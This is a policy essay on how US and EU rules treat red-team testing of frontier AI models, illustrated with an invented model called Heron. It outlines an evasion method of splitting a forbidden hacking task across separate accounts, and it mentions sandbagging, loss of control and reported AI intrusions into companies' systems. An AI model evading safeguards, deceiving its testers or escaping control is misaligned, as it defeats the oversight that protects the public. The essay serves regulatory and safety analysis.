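# Red-team testing as a regulatory requirement: what guidance must specify for the reports to mean anything

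## What red-team testing is, and how the US government came to ask for its results

Red-team testing of an AI system is a structured attempt to find harmful capabilities or failures in it by acting as an adversary or a misuser would. The testers may be people typing into a chat window or programs that send thousands of prompts. They look for behaviour the developer did not want and may not know about, such as giving working instructions for a weapon or revealing private data from the training material. In October 2023 the US government ordered the developers of the largest models to hand over the results of such tests. It had not yet decided what the tests should consist of, and the order lasted less than fifteen months. Under a second order, in June 2026, the government would instead test models itself for hacking ability if the developer agreed.

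By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a blue team represented the United States, according to earlier histories cited in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security specialists then adopted the practice, and AI developers came to it late. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, apart from those with a military or security background. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. The paper criticizes AI red-teaming for focusing narrowly on technical faults in models, whereas the older practice involved thinking critically about whether a proposed solution would work.

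### One model, five kinds of check

An imaginary model called Heron can help distinguish red-team testing from related practices. Heron is a general language model that writes and runs code, and its developer plans to sell it through a chat website. The developer has trained Heron to refuse requests for help breaking into computers, and a separate filter program reads each conversation and cuts off any that looks like an attack. All figures given for Heron are invented.

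The quickest check is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. Heron answers 150 of 200 questions about computer security correctly, so it scores 75%. A buyer or regulator can use that score to compare Heron with its rivals, but not to tell what a criminal could do with Heron over a weekend. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of work at Microsoft, describes red teaming as going beyond model-level benchmarks because a red team imitates real attacks on the whole product.

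A capability evaluation tests what a model is able to do, including things its safeguards would normally block. Heron's developer therefore gives testers a version with the refusals trained away and the filter disconnected, and they have it try to break into 40 practice networks. It succeeds on 12 of them, or 30%. The ordinary Heron might refuse nearly every time and break into only one of the 40, or 2.5%, which would understate its ability by a factor of twelve.

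For a safeguard test, the developer has to supply the version that customers will get, because the test measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop someone who tries to misuse the model. The testers send Heron 500 requests for forbidden help, worded in many ways. Fifteen of them (3%) get an answer that Heron should not have given.

A red team works from a threat model, which states who might cause which harm, and with what skills, resources and access to the model. Suppose the threat model describes three petty criminals who want to get into a hospital's payroll system and have two weeks and a paid account each. The testers play the criminals and choose their own methods. They might find that Heron refuses the job as a whole but helps with each piece when the pieces arrive through separate accounts. The safeguard test would have missed this, because each of its 500 requests stood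 alone. A red team reports the failure and how it came about, and only sometimes a percentage.

An audit checks the developer's conduct against a standard. The auditor looks up what the developer promised (for example, to test Heron before release and repair whatever the tests found), reads the records and reports whether it kept its word. The auditor can do this without prompting Heron. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan's warning that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they find. That seems right, because staff who expect a pass or a fail have a reason to keep quiet about problems they would gladly report if their task were to find them.

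These categories overlap. Capability evaluations and safeguard tests are defined by the question they address about a model, while red-team testing is defined by its method, so a red team can work on either question. Feffer and colleagues found that some early efforts testers called red-teaming were mainly open-ended exploration of what a base model could do. Heron's developer could truthfully report the 30%, the 3% or the story of the separate accounts as "results of red-team testing", and readers who each saw a different one would form very different ideas of how dangerous Heron is.

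### Two official definitions that do not agree

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In the rest of the definition, testing is only "often" done in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and only "most often" performed by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. A developer's lawyer might disregard these qualified parts, leaving a definition that would cover almost any organised test that looks for faults, including an automated overnight run through a list of harmful prompts.

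The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps to protect critical infrastructure from attack, has used a definition that depends on who does the testing. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post written for the agency, Spring and Bawa define red teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". They argue that AI testing should be part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, a framework that software engineers have used for more than four decades. They describe the AI branch of this framework as external testing, which includes red teaming. To answer the objection that AI is too different to fit, they point out that ordinary software can also kill. In 1986, flaws in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths, and flaws of that kind appear unpredictably and are hard to reproduce.

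If an outside firm attacks Heron with the developer's cooperation, the White House and CISA would both call it red teaming, but their definitions differ on in-house work. Suppose the developer's own staff spend six weeks testing Heron and find eleven ways past the filter, and an outside firm then spends one week and finds two more. The order's definition would count all thirteen as red-team findings, while CISA's would count only the outside firm's two. CISA's definition also includes some tests that the order's excludes. It doesn't require testers to act as adversaries, so a non-adversarial safety evaluation by an outsider would count.

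CISA's post could not change the order, which had its own definition, but the order's reporting clause shows why the choice of definition matters. For an interim period, the clause covered any red-team testing "that the company has conducted". Under CISA's definition, a company cannot conduct such a test on its own model and can only commission one. A regulator who requires "red-team testing" without defining it lets the developer choose between thirteen findings and two.

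### What testers were doing by the start of 2024

Because the definitions are so loose, it helps to know what people who said they were red-teaming did. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected six exercises from public reports. They were Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on its first and second Claude models, and the DEF CON event, where attendees attacked various models. The researchers also sorted 104 research papers. They stress that companies disclose only part of their methods, so the six cases show what companies chose to make public. The models are all old now, and the survey describes red-teaming as it was practiced when the White House issued its order.

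Red-team exercises varied in purpose and structure. Some organisations ran a single round of tests, while others ran several and used the early results to decide what to test next. One Anthropic exercise looked at risks to national security, but testers were more commonly asked to find "harmful" behaviour, with little said about what kind of harm or to whom. A vague brief didn't always uncover the wide range of problems organisers hoped for, because testers with limited time kept returning to whichever subject produced harmful answers most easily and might ignore harder ones.

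The teams differed just as much. Some consisted of hand-picked specialists in fields such as security, medicine or law, some of crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some of other language models. Crowdworkers and visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and used the model only through its ordinary programming interface. Specialists had few limits on time and sometimes got a version of the model without its guardrails. In two cases they worked for six or seven months before release. All of this was called red-teaming, so a regulator who read only "we red-teamed the model and found no serious problem" could not have known whether the test was a half-hour crowd exercise or a seven-month expert one.

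There was no standard for what to disclose. Organisations published specific examples of harmful behaviour in half of the cases, and in one of these the developer released the full set of 38,961 attacks. Where the testing concerned national security, the developer withheld the details as too sensitive. Organisations usually disclosed some costs for crowdworkers, such as their hourly rate, but not for specialists, and no case gave a complete figure. Feffer and colleagues think the lack of complete cost figures is hard to excuse, since they would help an attacker far less than a list of successful prompts would, and outside groups need to know the cost before they can attempt the same work.

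All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The problems may have been small, or the developers may have repaired them. Outsiders often could not judge, because the developers gave few specifics about repairs and followed no standard for reporting whether a repair had worked. Feffer and colleagues add that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its interests conflict, and that an external team that would recommend it usually lacks the power to stop the release.

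The research papers also varied in the risks they studied and the attackers they assumed. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt with risks whose definition and seriousness people may dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt with risks that nearly everyone would agree on, such as leaks of private data. Most of the rest covered both. The assumed attackers ranged from someone who can only type prompts to someone who can tamper with the training process. Success rates against these two kinds of attacker can't be compared with each other, even if both papers have "red-teaming" in the title.

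They concluded that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". In each of the six cases, they report, the exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to how heavily policymakers had relied on an activity with no agreed content, not to red-teaming itself. They propose a bank of questions for before, during and after the exercise, including which version of the model is tested, which threat model is used, whether the testers' resources match those of the real adversary, and who gets to see the report. Answers to these questions would have made the six exercises comparable, but a rule would also have to specify which answers are good enough.

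### The machinery of Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its red-teaming provisions depended on the Department of Commerce doing two jobs in the right sequence.

Section 4.1 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, 270 days (until 26 July 2024) to establish guidelines, with procedures and processes, that would enable developers to conduct red-team tests. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce only 90 days (until 28 January 2024) to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Those companies had to describe their training plans and the security around their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also had to report their models' results in red-team testing "based on guidance developed by NIST" and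 what they had done to improve safety.

So the duty to report fell due six months before the guidance on which the reports were to rest. The drafters had seen the gap and put a stopgap in it. Until NIST's guidance existed, companies had to include the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects:

- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
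- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication or propagation.

Nearly everything on this list is a question about capability. Whether Heron can find a security hole in a piece of software should be tested on the version with its safeguards off, yet the order's definition of red-teaming refers to flaws, vulnerabilities and undesirable behaviour, which suggests testing the version on sale. Elsewhere, the order counted a model as dual-use even if its developer sold it with safeguards against the dangerous uses. But it did not specify which version to test, so Heron's developer could have complied by submitting either the 30% or the 2.5%.

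The four interim subjects also left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the evasion of human control through deception. The order's definition of a dual-use model mentioned all of these alongside biological weapons.

The word "any" left a larger gap. During the interim period, companies had to report the results of any testing they had conducted, but the clause did not require them to test. If two developers had equally dangerous models, one could test thoroughly for all four subjects and report thirteen failures, while the other ran a short test on one subject and reported none. Both would have complied, and the second would have the better record. NIST's guidance might have closed this gap by specifying what a proper test involves, since the permanent version of the duty referred to results "based on" that guidance. But even that phrase comes closer to describing a test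 than to requiring one.

Under the order's temporary threshold, companies had to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. If Heron took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, its developer would have had to report.

### The Commerce rule of September 2024

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first sent a mandatory survey, on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning models of this kind. On 11 September it published a proposed rule to make the reporting regular (Federal Register, 2024). The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. The public had until 11 October to comment.

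Under the rule, a company that conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would have had to email BIS a notice. Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had the same duty, and BIS meant to handle the biological models in a separate survey. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. It would then have 14 days to resubmit any incomplete answers and seven days to provide any clarification BIS requested. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the work.

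The rule required BIS to ask how any finished dual-use model had performed in "relevant AI red-team testing" and what measures the company had taken in response. It copied the definition of red-teaming from the 2023 White House order almost word for word but left out the order's reference to NIST's guidance. The explanatory preamble cited the four interim subjects as a reason the government wanted the information, but the text that would have become law did not mention them. Only the word "relevant" indicated which red-team tests the questions covered. The text did not specify which version of a model the testers should have, how long or how hard they should try, whether they could be the developer's own staff, or how results should be written up. As under the order's interim clause, a company that had run no tests would have had no results to report.

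This approach is defensible because BIS kept the right to prescribe the form of the answers and to ask about more than the listed topics, so an official who received "3%" could ask what it was a percentage of. Questions are also easier to change than regulations, which matters when the technology changes every few months. And because the law treats such answers as confidential, a company could answer frankly. But BIS would have sent its questions to each company privately, and only after the company had given notice. A developer planning its tests could not have looked up what BIS would consider an adequate test, and any questions that arrived after testing ended could not have improved it.

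The preamble and the text of the regulation also differed on what a company had to report in later quarters. Suppose Heron's developer finishes training in June, gives notice on 15 July, answers BIS's questions in August and starts red-teaming in September. By 15 October it has neither started nor planned another training run. According to the preamble, the company would go on reporting "additions, updates, or changes". Under the text of the regulation, a company with no new run or cluster only affirms that fact each quarter. On that reading, the developer would never have to give the government its September results, which are the ones most worth having. Perhaps BIS would have fixed this after the comments came in.

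The proposed rule never became binding. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Order 14148, which rescinded Order 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rescission removed the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. By July 2026, no general federal duty to test had taken the rule's place, and the research service, which advises Congress, was still presenting the need for such requirements to members as an open question.

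### Order 14409: the government does the testing

The next order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, came on 2 June 2026 and does not mention red-teaming. It gives several agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination. Under the framework, which the agencies are to design with developers, developers can ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access to it.

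The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", meaning selected organisations that get it early, in part to strengthen their defences. Accounts of the order tend not to make clear which release is meant. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, gives the period as 30 days before release. If Heron's developer plans to give Heron to a group of banks and utilities on 1 March and to the public in May, the government's access can run from the end of January to 1 March, regardless of the public release date.

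Under the 2023 order, Order 14110, the developer tested the model and the government read the results. Under Order 14409 the government can run its own benchmark on the model, which removes the worry that a developer tested gently or reported selectively. But the scope has shrunk to hacking, so the process wouldn't show whether Heron could give excellent help with a biological weapon. Going by the order's wording, the process also measures only capability, so it wouldn't cover the question the red team answered about Heron, which was whether petty criminals could get round its safeguards by using separate accounts. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't train their models on its questions, but nobody outside can check whether those questions are any good.

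Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It is debatable whether practice has matched the text. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in its title. A developer that has watched the government take a rival's model offline may not see an invitation to share its own as entirely voluntary. The research service also sees weaknesses in the design: major developers may decline to take part, the agencies may set the criteria for covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

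The agencies finished roughly on schedule. On 3 August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had broken into other companies' computers, a White House official said that the tests were final. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official gave no details, including the metrics and how the government would report results. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, added that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained so on 13 October, when Conner wrote that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which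 models it covers or who has access to it.

The White House also signed a separate, voluntary one-page accord with six technology companies on 29 September. The companies agreed to audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signers have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. An order of the same day as the accord directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so anyone searching for later documents on these tests will need to know the new term.

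In October 2026, Heron's developer could look up the 2023 definition of red-teaming, which was no longer in force, and the 2024 reporting timetable, which had never taken effect. It would have had to ask the government what the current test measures, or what score would make Heron a covered model, and the order does not require the agencies to disclose more than they think appropriate.

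## What current laws and NIST's guidance ask for, and where they stop

In the European Union, Heron's developer would have much more to consult. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2025, requires companies that put the most powerful general-purpose models (those "with systemic risk") on the European market to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". Unlike the interim clause of Order 14110, Article 55 requires the testing itself.

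On how to test, the article refers only to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The detail is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers such as Heron's must still comply with Article 55. They may rely on the Code to show compliance until a European harmonised standard appears. A developer that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must convince the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

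The nearest American counterpart is AI 800-1, voluntary guidance that NIST wrote in response to Order 14110. NIST published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on 26 July 2024, the last day the order allowed. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed in January 2025.

The table compares Article 55, the Code and NIST's second draft on the same six questions. It leaves out Annex XI of the AI Act, California's SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and China's security standard for generative AI. It also leaves out the federal bills of 2026, such as the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act. The answers below don't apply to those laws, so anyone who has to comply with one needs to read its text.

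| Question | AI Act, Article 55 | Code of Practice | NIST AI 800-1, second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to test? | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Providers of the same models, if they sign | Nobody; the draft addresses developers of dual-use foundation models |
| For which risks? | Systemic risks at EU level | Mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and others the developer identifies | Deliberate misuse that threatens public safety |
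| How hard must testers try? | Protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art | At least state-of-the-art methods that also match the relevant misusers | As hard as possible, with allowance for any gap between testers and attackers |
| Who tests? | Open | A qualified team, plus independent outsiders with two exceptions | A red team able to succeed; independence is one factor in choosing it |
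| What must the developer report, and to whom? | Documentation of adversarial testing; serious incidents to the AI Office | A detailed Model Report to the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | A public transparency report |
| What does a bad result trigger? | A duty to mitigate the risk | No release, or a restricted one, until the developer judges the risk acceptable | A decision on whether to change or delay the release |

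### Who has to test, and for which dangers

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Heron's training took 2 × 10^26, twenty times that threshold. A rival model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would also have exceeded the AI Act's threshold, but its developer would not have had to report it under Order 14110, whose threshold was 10^26.

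The experts who led the drafting of the Code's chapter explained in an accompanying statement that they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They were worried about the threshold, because some estimates had hundreds of models passing it within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise it or to add measures of capability. The number of companies affects how demanding the rule can reasonably be. Four weeks of testing by outside specialists is a modest cost for a firm with a billion-dollar training budget. For the company behind the two-hundredth model over the line it might be prohibitive, and there might not be enough specialists to go round. (The Code does let small and medium-sized companies submit less detailed reports.)

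NIST's draft sets no computing threshold. It uses the definition in Order 14110, which covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, or could easily be modified to do so. This is a little circular, since a developer might have to test a model to learn whether the guidance on testing applies to it. That does no harm in a voluntary document, but in a statute the same definition would give developers a reason not to test their models.

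On risks, the Code names four that every signatory has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, such as the targeted distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe.

The developer must also use a structured process to search for other risks. The list covers the subjects that the interim clause of Order 14110 left out, including chemical weapons and the evasion of human control.

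NIST's drafts deal only with deliberate misuse. They would cover a criminal using Heron to break into a hospital, but not Heron copying itself to an outside server unprompted, which the Code would count as a possible loss of control. The 2024 draft at least listed help with "deception and obfuscation" among the misuses of concern, but the 2025 draft dropped the phrase. NIST does include sexual imagery of children and non-consensual intimate imagery, which are not among the Code's four named risks. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act separately bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate such material.

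Both texts call for a threat model for each risk, though neither uses that term. The 2024 NIST draft has "threat profiles", which specify a dangerous capability, an actor who might use it and the task the actor might accomplish. The Code has "systemic risk scenarios" and lets the developer choose their number and level of detail, provided these are appropriate. These scenarios affect the results because they help determine how hard the testers have to work under the Code.

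### How hard the testers have to try

Testers rarely see all a model can do on the first attempt. Bringing out its full ability is called elicitation, which can involve better prompts, more computing time, further training, or a better harness (the software that gives the model tools and memory, which these documents call scaffolding). Suppose Heron, with its safeguards off, breaks into 12 of the 40 practice networks using a basic harness. The testers then spend three weeks improving the harness, give Heron a larger token budget so that it can work for longer, and let it try again after failures. It now breaks into 22, raising its score from 30% to 55% without any change in what Heron can do.

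The Code's appendix on evaluations sets minimum requirements for this work. Developers must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming. They must also at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Their testing must also match how they expect people to use the model, so if the developer plans to sell Heron with programming tools, the testers need equivalent tools.

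The three petty criminals in Heron's threat model each have a paid account and two weeks to spare. Matching them would take little effort, and a developer might be tempted to write only scenarios like this and stop at 30%. The "state-of-the-art" requirement is meant to prevent this, because it applies however weak the imagined attacker is. For a strong attacker, the matching requirement could be the more demanding of the two. A professional ransomware gang might spend months on its harness, and the developer would have to match it.

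The Code specifies no minimum number of attempts, no token budget and no list of tools. If Heron's developer reported 30% and an official suspected that 55% was within reach, the official would have to argue from what other good laboratories do. This is workable if those laboratories publish their methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) tried to make such a comparison by checking the elicitation reported by eight developers against the Code's appendix. The practices it recorded included flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests on weapons. Such comparisons can capture only what developers choose to describe, so a firm that elicits well but publishes little about its methods will look careless.

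The Code's standard has also begun to appear in documents meant for other jurisdictions. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, drafted an example safety framework that draws on the Code and California's SB 53. Its evaluation section calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, all of which are terms from the Code.

NIST's wording became stricter between drafts. In 2024 it recommended testing systems that are "reasonably optimized for performance on the evaluation task". The 2025 wording is "Maximize model performance on evaluation tasks", whether through prompts, scaffolding, further training or other means. Nobody could comply with this literally, because testers can never know that they have reached the maximum. The next recommendation in the 2025 draft is more useful. If a threat actor could put more effort or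 resources into the model than the evaluators did, the evaluators should "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results".

The draft leaves open how to account for this gap. Suppose Heron's testers spent $5,000 on computing and the gang could spend $50,000. The developer could add a margin to the score, run a few expensive attempts to see how quickly the score rises with spending, or write a sentence acknowledging the gap. All three would arguably satisfy the draft, and writing the sentence would take by far the least effort. The Code is somewhat stricter because it requires a safety margin that allows for possible under-elicitation, although the size of the margin need only be "appropriate".

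NIST and the Code also differ on cheap tests. NIST suggests that developers might start with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and pay for more precise measurements only if the results are inconclusive or worrying. The Code allows lighter tests at chosen points during development, but they don't replace the full assessment before release. NIST's approach saves money on plainly weak models, but it depends on the cheap test being easier than the real task. If Heron failed a quiz about network security but could still hack a network by trial and error, a developer relying on the quiz would wrongly conclude that it lacked the capability.

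### Which version of the model

Order 14110 let developers choose whether to test with safeguards on or off, but a signatory of the Code has to address both conditions. Testers must have adequate access, including, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluations must also check how well the safeguards work under adversarial pressure, and the depth of this check depends on how much the case for release relies on them. The developer then has to report how the risks with safeguards in place compare with the risks "with the model fully elicited".

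So if the developer argues that Heron is safe to sell because it refuses hacking requests, the safeguard test has to be thorough. If the developer argues instead that Heron can't hack well enough to matter even without safeguards, the argument depends mainly on the capability evaluation, and a lighter safeguard test might be enough. This is a sensible way to distribute effort, and it makes the developer commit to a reason for thinking the model safe.

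NIST's drafts separate the two jobs by name. Practice 4.1 covers capabilities, and Practice 4.2 reserves the term "red-teaming" for testing whether threat actors could get past safeguards. But the glossary of the 2025 draft keeps the much wider definition from Order 14110. A developer who consulted only the glossary could report the 30% as a red-team result, while one who followed Practice 4.2 would report the 3% from the safeguard test. Practice 4.2 is therefore a better source than the glossary for anyone borrowing a definition from the document.

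The passage on red-teaming changed more than any other part of the testing guidance. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post with later updates, reports that the second draft incorporated comments from more than 70 experts. Some changes make the tests more precise. The 2025 draft adds that developers should choose a performance metric for the red team, and that they might test the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product. If the red team attempts a harmless stand-in for the real crime, the stand-in has to be at least as easy as the crime, because failing at a harder task would prove little.

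Other changes weaken the guidance. Under the 2024 draft, a developer that wanted to justify calling misuse unlikely was to "verify that an adequately resourced red team is unable to misuse the model", which put the burden of proof on the developer. The 2025 version only has the developer "evaluate whether" such a team can succeed. The earlier draft also recommended relying on external experts who were "meaningfully independent" of the developer, while the 2025 version treats independence as one factor to consider alongside expertise and diversity of perspectives. It also drops the recommendation to state how long a red-team result should count as valid. That is arguably a real loss, since a safeguard that held in March may fail in June after someone posts a new attack online.

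### Who does the testing

The Code requires testing by both the developer's own team and independent outsiders. Both groups need technical skill and knowledge of the danger in question. Qualifications the Code gives as examples include a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. Both groups also need enough computing power and engineering help to spot the bugs and refusals that would artificially lower a score. The Code gives few figures, but it says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, whereas the conference visitors Feffer and colleagues described had under an hour.

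A developer can go without outside testers in two ways. One is to look for qualified evaluators and fail to find any, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception seems hard to avoid while specialists are scarce, but the developer decides who is qualified.

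The other is to show that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. Suppose the developer builds a smaller model, Heron Lite, which scores no higher than Heron on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. If the developer foresees no materially different way of causing harm, and knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, Heron Lite needs no outside evaluation. This saves a month of work on a model that adds little danger. But a reference model that went on the market before the Code appeared need not have gone through the full assessment. The benchmarks also won't show whether Heron Lite's refusals are easier to get past, and the developer has to count that difference only if it knows about it or could reasonably suspect it.

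Outside testing continues after release, with signatories giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. NIST recommends comparable legal protection for researchers but sets no time limit.

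### What the regulator receives

A signatory sends its results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report has to contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, it has to describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation, and comparisons with human performance where these apply. The developer also has to describe the access and resources each group of testers had. An official who read "3%" would then know what it was a percentage of and how hard the testers had tried.

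The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can reveal a widespread fault. If Heron had refused to take part in 24 of the 40 network tests, which would make its capability score nearly worthless, five random samples would include at least one refusal more than 99% of the time. Rare failures are much easier to miss. In the safeguard test, 15 of 500 requests got a forbidden answer, and five random samples would include one of these only about 14% of the time. With 100 samples, the chance rises to about 97%. The AI Office can request more samples, and developers must include any individual transcript that materially affects the understanding of the risk.

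The reporting schedule could leave the AI Office without Heron's test results for up to three weeks after the model went on sale. Developers normally give the Office the report by the time they release the model. If the Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may take up to 15 more business days, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report has to explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and how the model might change the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the test results.

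After that, developers must update the report when something materially undermines their case for release. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. If they deliberately change a model in a way that calls for a new assessment, they must finish the assessment and update the report before the changed version goes on sale. The 2024 Commerce rule did not make release depend on testing in this way.

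The AI Office receives Model Reports with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public gets much less, because signatories commit to publishing summaries only "as necessary". NIST has no regulator to receive reports, so it recommends a public transparency report with the methods and results of evaluations, including "as much detail about the data and evaluation methodology as can be disclosed" without risk to public safety. For red-teaming, the 2025 draft recommends recording the goal and the team's expertise, resources, access and time, with a "high-level summary" of the results. The 2024 draft had also recommended summarizing the strategies the red team pursued, which would help a reader judge whether it had missed an obvious one.

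### What a bad result sets off

Under the Code, a developer may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards, and assess the risks again. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led a developer to hold back a model, so a rule that ties the decision to go ahead to the test results is a considerable change.

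But the developer writes the criteria. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. Suppose Heron's developer starts its next tier at 50% of the practice networks and adds a safety margin of 15 points to any score. With the basic harness, Heron's 30% becomes 45%, and the developer can proceed with its existing safeguards. With the better harness, 55% becomes 70%, and Heron needs the next tier's stronger safeguards. Three weeks of work by the testers made that difference. The developer could also have avoided the stronger safeguards by starting the tier at 75%, as long as it could justify that figure to the AI Office.

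NIST also lets developers decide how much risk is tolerable, and its second draft softened the advice on what to do when risk exceeds that level. The 2024 heading was "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed", and the text beneath it mentioned that developers might modify, delay or cancel a release. The 2025 heading recommends "appropriate deployment strategies", and the text no longer mentions cancellation.

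The European rules depend on the AI Office for enforcement, and it could not enforce them during Article 55's first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

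If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq. It could then compare its own score with the developer's, and would have its clearest opportunity yet to decide what "state-of-the-art" elicitation means in practice. It would need the staff to do this. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and warned that a regulator with ordinary recruitment rules would lose the best candidates to other employers.

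A test can cause an incident that the developer has to report. If Heron escaped its practice networks and caused a serious cybersecurity breach at a real company, the Code would require the developer to send an initial report within five days of learning of Heron's involvement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

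### What a fixed test gains and loses

These texts would be much less vague if they prescribed the test. China's security standard for generative AI moves in that direction by specifying question banks and pass rates. Suppose a regulator publishes 400 forbidden requests and lets a developer sell its model if the model refuses at least 392 of them, or 98%. Heron refuses 396 and passes. The developer knew beforehand what it had to do, and nobody has to argue about the state of the art. A small company could run the test in an afternoon, and an official could repeat it and expect nearly the same score.

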